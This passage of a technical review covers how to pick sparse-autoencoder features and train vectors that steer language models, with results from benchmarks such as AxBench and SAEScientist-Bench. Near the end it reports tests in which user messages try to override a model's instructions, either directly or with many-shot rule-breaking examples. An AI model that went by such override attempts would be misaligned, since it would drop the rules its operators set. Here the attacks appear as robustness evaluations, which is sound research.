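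People can also supply the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a given feature was active. They tested how well a high share predicted each tag and kept the 50 feature–tag pairs that matched best. They dropped rare tags. They also dropped features that scored poorly on a measure of direct effect on the output, though this second filter made only a modest difference.

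Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B far better than the SAE features in AxBench. On several forums they came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but they remained behind prompting. Part of the gain came from the tags, which are simpler than typical feature labels and raised the scores for prompting too. But the selected features also steered better than random ones under their original labels, so the method seems to pick better features. However, it keeps only the highest-confidence pairs, while a user with a particular description needs a feature for it even if the best match in the dictionary is poor. The tags are also topics, which are probably easier to match than behaviors.

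### Searching the labels by meaning

The quickest way to find features for a description is to compare the description with every feature's label and take the closest matches. The comparison uses embeddings, so "be funny" can match a label about jokes even if the two share no words.

Farhang and colleagues tested a version of this on tasks with right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 read 24 example questions and wrote ten short instructions on how to think about questions of that type. For each instruction, a label search found the two closest features in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, giving 20 features in total. An optimizer then tried 100 combinations of feature strengths on 500 training questions and kept the three best.

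On a test of common sense, in which the model fills a blank in an English sentence, the three steered versions improved on the unsteered model. On new questions, they also did much better than versions that used 20 random features and the same optimization. The gains carried over well to Portuguese and partly to Japanese and Chinese, although the tuning had used only English. Two of the three versions beat the unsteered model on a test of logical inference, and there was little improvement in judging product reviews. The comparison with random features matters because an optimizer with 20 strengths to adjust can find some improvement with almost any features. It suggests that the labels as a group contain real information about what the features do, but it doesn't validate each label, since a few good features among the 20 could account for the whole gain.

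### Comparing activations on contrasting texts

The labels are not needed at all if there are example texts. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives a typical rule. For each feature i, the program computes

Δᵢ = (average zᵢ on texts with the behavior) − (average zᵢ on neutral texts)

The method keeps the k features with the largest differences and builds the steering vector from their directions. It uses the same kind of data as a difference in means but discards everything outside the chosen features.

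Suppose the texts are playful and serious answers, and the averages for four features look like this:

| Feature label | Playful answers | Serious answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and wordplay | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Short replies | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Food and cooking | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Formal vocabulary | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

With k = 1, the vector contains only jokes and wordplay. With k = 2, it also makes the answers shorter, which is the same problem that a difference in means has. But "Short replies" now appears by name in a list, so a person or program can delete it before steering, whereas a difference in means would leave it hidden. This safeguard depends on the labels being accurate, and a single feature may still mix several behaviors.

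*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes two other rules for ranking features. SAIF compares how often a feature is active in the two sets of texts, while STA considers both how often and how strongly it is active. The paper's own method adds features similar to the selected ones, which improved steering. This fits with Goodfire's echoes, since steering a concept that the dictionary has split into several near-duplicates may require all of them.

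A contrast usually produces far too many candidates. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", tests every feature for a difference between groups of prompts, and keeps those whose difference is both statistically significant and large. A language model then screens the remaining features against the request. In their tests on language families, it kept only 0.2% to 4% of them. Having a language model make the final choice is a third way to select features, and it can follow either a label search or a contrast.

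### Auto Steer as a complete pipeline

Goodfire's Auto Steer combined these parts in a commercial product. It took a description such as "be funny", generated contrasting examples, used them to choose features, and optimized a value for each. The resulting list of feature numbers and values, called a sparse edit set, is much easier to inspect than a steering vector with thousands of numbers. Users could look up each feature's label and save the modified model as a small file. They could also make an edit conditional, for instance by turning up features for jokes only while the model was talking like a pirate, and could generate the condition from a short description too.

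The hard part is choosing the feature strengths. Goodfire illustrated this by varying the strength of a single pirate-speech feature while Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. At 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared, and at around 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most facts were still correct, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model gave measurements in knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude, which rated the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave them high scores. An automatic tool that uses a judge like this to choose strengths could easily pick one that makes the answers factually wrong.

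Goodfire no longer offers Auto Steer. In February 2026, about 14 months after launching Ember, the company announced on its research pages that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and the API through which customers used Auto Steer. Goodfire has released its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, so others can build something similar, but they may not be able to rerun the published tests of the original tool.

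### What Auto Steer did to the answers

Two experiments tested Auto Steer while it was available. The first, a week-long pilot in January 2025, used ten descriptions, 30 prompts for each, and the same two Llama models as the later study. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed behavior no more than a simple instruction in the prompt. Steered toward creativity and prompted for a story about a magical forest, the model began one answer with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued in that way. The features had apparently made the model talk about creativity instead of writing creatively.

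The pilot also included an "Agentic" method, in which a label search returned the ten features closest to the description, and Llama 3.3 70B picked three of them and set their strengths. When Llama 3.3 70B was also the model being steered, this method beat Auto Steer on both behavior and coherence. Reading the labels may have helped, or the language model may just have chosen smaller strengths.

Sprejer and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 14 descriptions. Ten were harmless, such as "funny" or "concise and direct", and four were related to safety, such as "misleading and ambiguous". The steered models answered 171 exam questions from MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects, and had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. The test combined every question with every description under four conditions, giving 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o mini scored behavior and coherence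 on five-point scales.

| | No instruction | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

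Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered the small model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the large model's by more than 13. The behavior scores cluster at 1 and 5, so an average of 3.34 does not describe a typical answer. For most combinations of question and description, the edit either worked completely or did nothing.

The averages also combine two different groups of descriptions. Answers to exam questions are already professional, analytical and technical, so these descriptions left little to change. Humor, emotion, empathy and motivation were almost absent from the normal answers, with behavior scores of 1.0 to 1.2, and Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5. These large changes reduced accuracy the most. The small model's accuracy fell to 32% with "humorous", 33% with "emotional" and 25% with "educational", which is what random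 guessing would achieve on questions with four options. With "concise", it was 61%. The large model lost less accuracy, but "motivational" still cut it to 36%.

The cause of the damage is less clear. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's reasoning, and they note that incoherent answers were wrong more often. Answers with coherence near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for answers with coherence of 5. But they also counted an answer as wrong if it didn't state a choice in the required format, and incoherent answers often didn't. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unfinished answers to questions the model could have answered correctly.

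They also argue that the descriptions do not cause the accuracy loss, since prompting with the same descriptions did not lower accuracy. However, the prompts hardly changed the behavior, and on the large model they raised the average score by only 0.02 points. A prompt that did make the model answer exam questions humorously might also have lowered accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that the features were set too strongly. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, and in Goodfire's pirate example the style changed completely at a strength where most facts were still right. A lower setting might have kept much of the behavior with less loss of accuracy. The study therefore shows that the defaults a customer would have used were poor, at least for exam questions on these two models, but not whether Auto Steer picked the wrong features or set good ones too high.

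### Can an AI agent find the right feature?

*SAEScientist-Bench* tests feature selection on its own. Tan and colleagues gave ten AI agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) a concept such as "Portuguese" or "job postings". Each agent had to find the single best feature for it among the 131,072 in one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, three of them at two layers, and each agent attempted every task three times.

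The agents could not see any labels. They could send up to 64 texts of their own at a time and receive either the most active features or the values of particular features they wanted to check. They could not steer the model, so they had to judge every feature by when it was active. The benchmark compares their choices with expert reference features, some of them from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, on three scores:

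- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is among all active features with the expert's choice, which gets 100.
- **Selectivity** is 100 if the feature is more active on every text with the concept than on every control text, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The controls include traps, such as English sentences about Portuguese.
- **Steering** measures how much more of the concept appears in the output when the feature is turned up. GPT-4o rates this from 0 to 4. The score subtracts the rating for the unsteered model or for a random direction, whichever is higher, and converts the rest to a percentage.

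These are the results for the expert features and five of the agents:

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents came close to the experts on selectivity but reached only a little over half of the experts' steering score. The selectivity comparison slightly favors the experts, because Tan and colleagues checked the expert features on the same texts they later used for scoring. The steering gap is too large to be explained by an advantage of this kind.

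The agents sometimes misread their own data. In one attempt to find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose had a higher value on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). It submitted the feature anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature that responds to reports of clinical symptoms. It wrote a good control text, a patient history with no symptoms, but the feature activated on it at 70, which the agent's report treated as negligible. The feature was probably tracking the format of clinical notes. With the feature turned up, Gemma answered a request to introduce itself with "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

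The same kind of control worked well when the agent interpreted the result correctly. While looking for a feature that represents cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with a value of 33 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tested that feature on "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. It concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and chose the expert's feature instead.

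More testing did not reliably lead to better choices, however. Claude Opus 5 chose the expert feature in 25 of its 60 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24. When Sonnet 5 missed the expert feature, it had usually never tested it. Opus 5 tested and rejected it in 27 attempts. On the 13 tasks where every agent chose a different feature at least once, the features Opus 5 preferred to the expert feature had an average steering score of only 11.

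This could happen because a feature's activation poorly predicts how well it steers. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that activated so weakly on Portuguese texts that it ranked around 640th, while the expert's feature ranked 13th. Sol's feature still steered slightly better, scoring 89 against 85. For real estate listings, the expert feature separated the texts perfectly but scored only 39 for steering, while two features found by agents scored 90 and 94. The expert features' scores are therefore not an upper limit on how well the dictionary's features can steer.

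A feature with a high steering score can also damage the text, as in the pirate example. The real estate feature that scored 94 produced broken text in 53% of its outputs, and the one that scored 90 did so in 33%. Across the 13 tasks, when agents chose something other than the expert feature, 21% to 32% of outputs were broken, depending on the agent. The steered model also largely ignored its instructions, scoring about 1 out of 4 on average for following them. To avoid broken text, Tan and colleagues chose each steering strength using five trial prompts and rejected settings that caused it, but five prompts were evidently too few.

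Choosing the best of several attempts might improve steering. Grok 4.6 averaged 31.5, but keeping only its best attempt at each task would have raised its score to 46.0, closing more than half of the gap to the experts. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the final test to pick the best attempts. Still, the agents often found a good feature in one attempt and a useless one in another, and they could not tell which was which without turning the features up.

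## Choosing features by their effect on the output

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench often picked features that were active on the right texts but steered poorly. One reason is that SAE training does not reward features for affecting the output. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that the resulting features need not be causally useful for steering. Several methods therefore measure or estimate how changing a feature affects the output.

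### The input score and the output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that promote something in the output. They score every feature for each role, and both scores use a list of 20 tokens. The model's last step converts an activation into a score for every token. To make the list, they apply this step to the feature's direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. For one feature, the list begins with variants of "hair".

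The input score uses up to 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active. In each sentence, it takes the token where the feature had its highest value:

input score = share of these tokens that are on the word list

The output score comes from an experiment. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the software turns the feature up very strongly. Among the tokens on the word list, the software finds the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has N tokens, then

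P = (1 − r/N) × p

output score = P with the feature turned up − P without the change

Suppose the tokens that activate a feature most strongly are on its word list in 45 of 50 cases, so its input score is 0.9. The vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Before the feature is turned up, the highest-ranked word on the list has a probability of 0.0001. Afterward, that word is at rank 40 with a probability of 0.002. The output score is therefore about 0.002, so the feature is a good detector but hardly affects the output. If the word had reached rank 1 with a probability of 0.7, the output score would have been about 0.7.

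One such detector, in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strengths did not move the text toward its concept. At a high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". The hair feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a readable sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

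Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that commonly follow the words on their list. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. A search of the labels could therefore return an early-layer feature that matches the description perfectly but is useless for steering.

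The output score can rule out weak features, but it does not use the description, so another method has to find the relevant ones. The score also depends on a single next word, which suits topics better than behaviors. A feature that makes answers shorter may not promote any particular word, so filtering by this score could wrongly reject it.

### What filtering by output score gained

Arad and colleagues first steered with each feature while the model continued 50 short openings, and counted how many words from the feature's list appeared. The average was 0.5–0.6 words per text for all features and 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. The filter also helped among late-layer features alone, so it does more than pick the right layers. However, the filter and the measure of success both use the same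 word list, which favors the method.

AxBench is a more independent test, because an LLM judge grades the text against the feature's label. These are the overall scores, out of 2, for Gemma 2 9B:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

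Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published SAE scores, which are lower than those from their own unfiltered run. Compared with that run, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. The filtered scores therefore cover only the concepts that the SAE steers best, while the prompting score covers all concepts.

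Jørgensen and Hansen present their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench's negative results on SAE features. Their features, which they matched to human tags, came close to LoRA's performance but not to prompting's. They filtered features for direct effect on the output, using this output score with a threshold of 0.001. The filter helped modestly, which is consistent with the table above, where the same threshold raises the score at layer 31 by only 0.03.

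They also tuned the strength separately for every pair of feature and label. The model answered 20 requests at each of 20 strengths. They repeatedly chose the best strength on 15 of the requests and computed the score on the other five. This tuning probably doesn't explain the improvement, because random features with their original labels scored about as badly as AxBench had reported. But it would take an automatic tool a lot of compute, because the tool would have to generate and judge 400 answers for every new description.

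The selected features nearly matched prompting on the concept score, but they scored lower overall because the steered answers often drifted from the request or read badly. With a "China" feature turned up, a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. Some of the judge's zeros look too harsh, however. An "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a small bird, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Their method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the evidence for the rebuttal comes from only one model.

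### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Computing an output score requires running the model once for each feature, and the score covers only one prompt. A gradient can estimate the effect of every feature at once. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, and let F(H) be a number that measures the output, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The gradient ∇F(H) lists, for each number in H, how fast F would rise if that number increased slightly. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust the weights, produces the whole list.

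If an intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations, multiplying the edit by the gradient, number by number, and summing the products gives its approximate effect on F. The average over prompts is the *attribution*:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Here E is the average, and the raised T marks the sum of products. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this quantity to judge other ways of selecting features.

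Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and F is the log-probability of a playful answer. Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering at strength 2 adds (2, 0) for A and (1.2, 1.6) for B.

| | Gradient | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (0.1, 0.5) | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.92 |
| Prompt 2 | (−0.1, 0.3) | 2 × −0.1 = −0.2 | 1.2 × −0.1 + 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 |
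| Attribution | | 0 | 0.64 |

B raises the log-probability of the playful answer by 0.64 on average, which nearly doubles its probability. A raises the log-probability on one prompt and lowers it by the same amount on the other, so its average effect is zero. The calculation doesn't use the values of A and B on these prompts, so A could be the more active feature on every playful text and still be useless for steering. Real features can also behave like A. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that earlier studies found steering effects that vary with the input and sometimes oppose the intended direction, so the effects on individual prompts are worth checking alongside the average.

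A translating program also has to turn the description into F. For "be playful", it could have a language model write a playful and a serious answer to the same question, and use the difference between their log-probabilities as F. The result would depend on those two texts, much as a difference in means depends on its examples.

### Why activations alone cannot settle the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic computed only from activations and outputs, including correlations and differences in average activation, can determine what an intervention will do.

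For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1 and 3. The output could equal the first number, the first number plus 100 times the second, or the first number minus 100 times the second. All three rules fit the data perfectly because the second number is always 0. An intervention that adds 1 to the second number would change the output by 0, 100 or −100, depending on which rule the model follows. A researcher can't tell from these data even whether the effect is positive or negative.

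The same problem arises whenever an edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed prompts do not differ. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, which can differ in at most ten independent directions. The activations have thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. More prompts would cover more directions. The proof also allows for a very wide range of possible rules, so someone who could justify a narrower range might learn more from the same data. An open-weight model requires neither more prompts nor a narrower range of rules, because the gradient shows directly how the output responds.

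Even with plenty of data, a correlation can mislead. To show how, Guo and colleagues compare attribution with a linear probe, a straight-line fit that predicts the output from a feature's score. Multiplying the slope of the line by the average size of the edit gives the change that the probe implies, ρ(Δ). The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

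Each term has a simple example:

| Term | Activations and output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1, and F = x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | x and y are always equal, and F = y | Add 1 to x | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2, and F = x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual appears when the output follows a curve. For example, a straight line through two observed points can have a slope of 1 while the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term appears when the feature x varies together with another variable y that drives the output. The probe's estimate for x then includes y's effect, but the intervention changes only x. This can easily happen with an SAE's near-duplicate features, which are often active together. The edit-gradient covariance appears when the size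 of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering that adds the same amount everywhere, but it can matter for ablation, which sets a feature's value to zero and so makes a larger edit where the feature is more active.

### Testing attribution on real features

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks had short, definite answers, such as capitals, antonyms and sums. F was the log-probability of the answer, rescaled within each task.

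For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, a statistical measure of how important each feature is for predicting the output, selected 39 features for this task. Switching off its top feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. The 23rd feature had evidently been suppressing "Turkish". The gradient predicted changes in the rescaled log-probability of 0.012 for the top feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

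The broader tests, which switched off single features on new prompts, are better evidence. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance because it often predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. It reads only the last token, and many features are active only on earlier tokens. Probes that average over all the prompt's tokens largely avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

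They also steered very weakly along the directions with the largest probe slopes. The attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. A correlation can therefore be a very poor estimate of an effect's size, even when it has the right sign.

Finally, they used several rules to choose sets of up to ten features and switched off each set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution sets also beat those chosen by differences in average activation, the rule in *Right Token, Right Time*, in 24 combinations and those chosen by FDFI in 23, though the advantage over FDFI could be due to chance. The comparison favors attribution because it scores sets by how much they change the answer's log-probability, even though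 the attribution sets are chosen to produce a large change and such a change is not necessarily the desired one.

### Large steps and side effects

Attribution assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. In the table of toy cases, setting x to zero changes the output by −1 when x is 2 and by nothing when x is already 0, an average of −0.5. The probe gives this average, but attribution gives an effect twice as large because the curve flattens as x approaches zero.

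Real models show the same weakness. Guo and colleagues checked how often each measure's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest steering effect for its step size, again over 28 combinations of model and task. Picking at random would succeed in about 3 of them. The step sizes below are in standard deviations of the feature's score or in multiples of its highest observed value.

| Size of the step | Attribution | Probe slope | FDFI |
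|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 × highest value | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × highest value | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 × highest value | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At five times the highest value, the attribution was off by more than half for most features. At Goodfire's maximum setting, roughly the highest value itself, attribution is still helpful but no longer reliable. The output score uses a much larger intervention and measures the result instead of extrapolating. Attribution could narrow a dictionary to a shortlist with little compute, and steering could then test each candidate at the intended strength.

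Steering with a strong feature may also have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether these can be predicted before steering, using properties such as the feature's direction and which other features are active alongside it. These properties partly predicted how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts and how much it changes other features. But the best predictors differed between models, so a screening rule developed on one model may not work on another.

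### Multiplying a feature's value by its gradient

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, apply the same idea to find the features behind an answer the model has already given. Their method, GradSAE, starts from the change in the model's score for its answer when a feature's value drops to zero at one token. It approximates this change with a gradient:

influence ≈ feature's value × rate at which the answer's score rises with that value

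The method averages the result over the input tokens. A feature with a value of 8 and a rate of 0.01 has an influence of 0.08. Another with a value of 2 and a rate of 0.2 has an influence of 0.4, so it ranks higher despite being less active.

Shu and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, using Gemma 2 9B at layer 9. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and then switched off the top features according to each ranking. The table shows how many answers were still exactly right:

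| Features switched off | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The features that GradSAE ranked highest mattered more to the answers than those with the highest activations. Switching off the lowest-ranked features left about 98% of the answers intact under either ranking. The two sets of top features, with about 51 in each, had only 18% of their features in common. The difference between the methods was larger at layers 20 and 31, and it also appeared in Llama 3 8B.

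When the question changed but the passage stayed the same, about 90% of the top features by activation remained, compared with 50% for GradSAE. Activation mostly reflects the passage, which makes up most of the input, while the gradient identifies the features that matter for the question.

Steering the model to a different answer was much harder than breaking its original one. An answer can depend on a feature that cannot produce a different answer by itself. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, and checked whether the model gave the other question's answer. With ten features, this worked in 8.0% of cases when features were chosen by GradSAE and 4.6% when they were ranked by activation. With about 51 features, the rates fell to 3.4% and 0.2% because the larger replacement damaged the output.

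Another drawback of GradSAE when adding a new behavior is that it assigns zero influence to any feature whose value is zero, even if turning the feature up would have a large effect. To find a playfulness feature, a program would therefore have to run GradSAE on playful texts, where the feature is already active. Attribution for a fixed steering edit does not have this problem.

### Adding a feature's neighbors

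*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* starts from evidence that activation statistics miss useful features. In one experiment, the researchers kept the 50 highest-ranked features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the top 100. Larger sets did not solve the problem, as performance leveled off or fell.

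The proposed explanation is that only some of a concept's near-duplicate features rank highly. The method, NIFS, takes a high-ranked feature and finds the features with the most similar directions in a somewhat larger candidate pool. It adds these neighbors to the set and repeats this with the next high-ranked feature until the set is full. It scales each neighbor's contribution by its similarity, so a neighbor with a similarity of 0.4 gets 40% of its usual weight.

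The researchers added NIFS to four existing selection rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks were changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and controlling whether the model relies on the text it is given or on its memory. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of rule, model and task, but usually by only about one percentage point. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for reducing toxicity in Llama 2 7B with features chosen by differences in average activation. Fluency hardly changed. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, NIFS helped in 11 of 12 combinations, again mostly by small amounts.

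Adding neighboring features worked better than adding random features from the same pool, which supports the idea that similar features share useful effects. But NIFS never measures those effects, and it inherits mistakes from the original ranking. One of the top five features for reducing toxicity had a label about medical test results, and its closest neighbor had a label about punctuation. Checking each feature's effect on the output might have ruled out both.

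## Learning the intervention by training

A difference in means and an SAE feature both come from activations on existing text. Training instead adjusts the edit based on the model's output. Each step runs the model with the edit in place, measures how far the output is from a text that shows the wanted behavior, and uses the gradient to improve the edit. The model's own weights stay fixed. Some methods train a separate edit for each description, while others train one network that handles any description.

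### One vector for one description

AxBench supplies the usual training data. For each description, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses that include the concept, and the model to be steered writes 72 ordinary responses to other requests. Wu and colleagues trained vectors to make the 72 responses that include the concept as likely as possible, but these vectors scored only 0.026 out of 2 on average, while single SAE features scored 0.165.

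Their own method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It trains one vector w both to detect the concept and to produce it. The detection value at token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

During training, the edit adds mw to every activation, where m is the average of the k highest detection values in the text. The objective is

loss = −log p(positive response | request, edit) + λ × (sum of the aᵢ outside the top k)

The first term falls as the positive response becomes more likely. The second penalizes detection on all but k tokens, so w learns to respond only where the concept is most evident. The steering strength is the highest detection value in a set of test texts, multiplied by a factor chosen separately for each description.

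Training only for detection does not ensure good steering. A linear probe trained this way recognized the concepts as well as ReFT-r1 did (0.940 against 0.938, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but it scored only 0.098 for steering. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together may be the key to better steering.

Later results cast doubt on this explanation. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, went back to the simple objective, which only makes the positive responses more likely. They varied the strength at random during training, so the vector had to work over a range of strengths, and they tuned the training settings for each model. These vectors averaged 0.65 at the same four sites, better than ReFT-r1, so the simple objective was evidently workable and the first attempt had trained its vectors badly.

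### Preferring one response to another

Making a positive response likely does not tell the vector what to move away from. Wu, Yu and colleagues address this with RePS, which trains on pairs of responses to the same request x. One response, yᶜ, contains the concept, and the other, y, is ordinary. RePS compares how likely the two are, first with the vector added and then with it removed:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, vector added) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, vector added)

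Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x, vector removed) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, vector removed)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when adding the vector favors the response with the concept and removing it favors the ordinary one. Removing the vector means deleting the part of each activation that points along it. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1, and they grow when the preferred response is much less likely than the other under the unsteered model.

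An earlier method, BiPO, also compares the two responses but rewards the vector for staying close to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this works against steering, because a vector has to depart from the original model to produce a response that is very unlikely without steering, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. In their tests, BiPO vectors scored about 0.2 at each site.

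RePS vectors averaged 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the simple objective and 0.894 for prompting. They beat prompting at only one of the four sites, layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. Their advantage over the simple objective shrank on larger models. On Gemma 3 27B, where the test used fewer concepts and longer answers, RePS scored 1.269, the simple objective 1.228 and prompting 1.547.

The same vectors can also suppress a concept when applied with negative strength. To test this, Wu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the requests to invite the concept and gave high scores to responses that left it out. An instruction to avoid the concept worked better than the vector on every model, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B.

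The order changed when the user's message tried to talk the model out of its instructions. This test used 20 rule-like behaviors that a program can check:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The instruction did worse on the larger model, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones. In another attack, the user's message contained a long series of examples that broke the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector again resisted the attack much better than an instruction placed before the message. An instruction placed after the message did about as well as the vector but tended to leak into the answer.

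These results are plausible because a user's text cannot cancel a vector the way it can contradict an instruction. But the attacks targeted written instructions, and the tests do not cover an attacker who knows about the vector and looks for wording that gets around it.

### Copying what a prompt does

Since prompting is hard to beat, one could train a vector to imitate it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as an intervention that the model carries out on itself. They have the model answer a request preceded by an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is what the instruction contributed.

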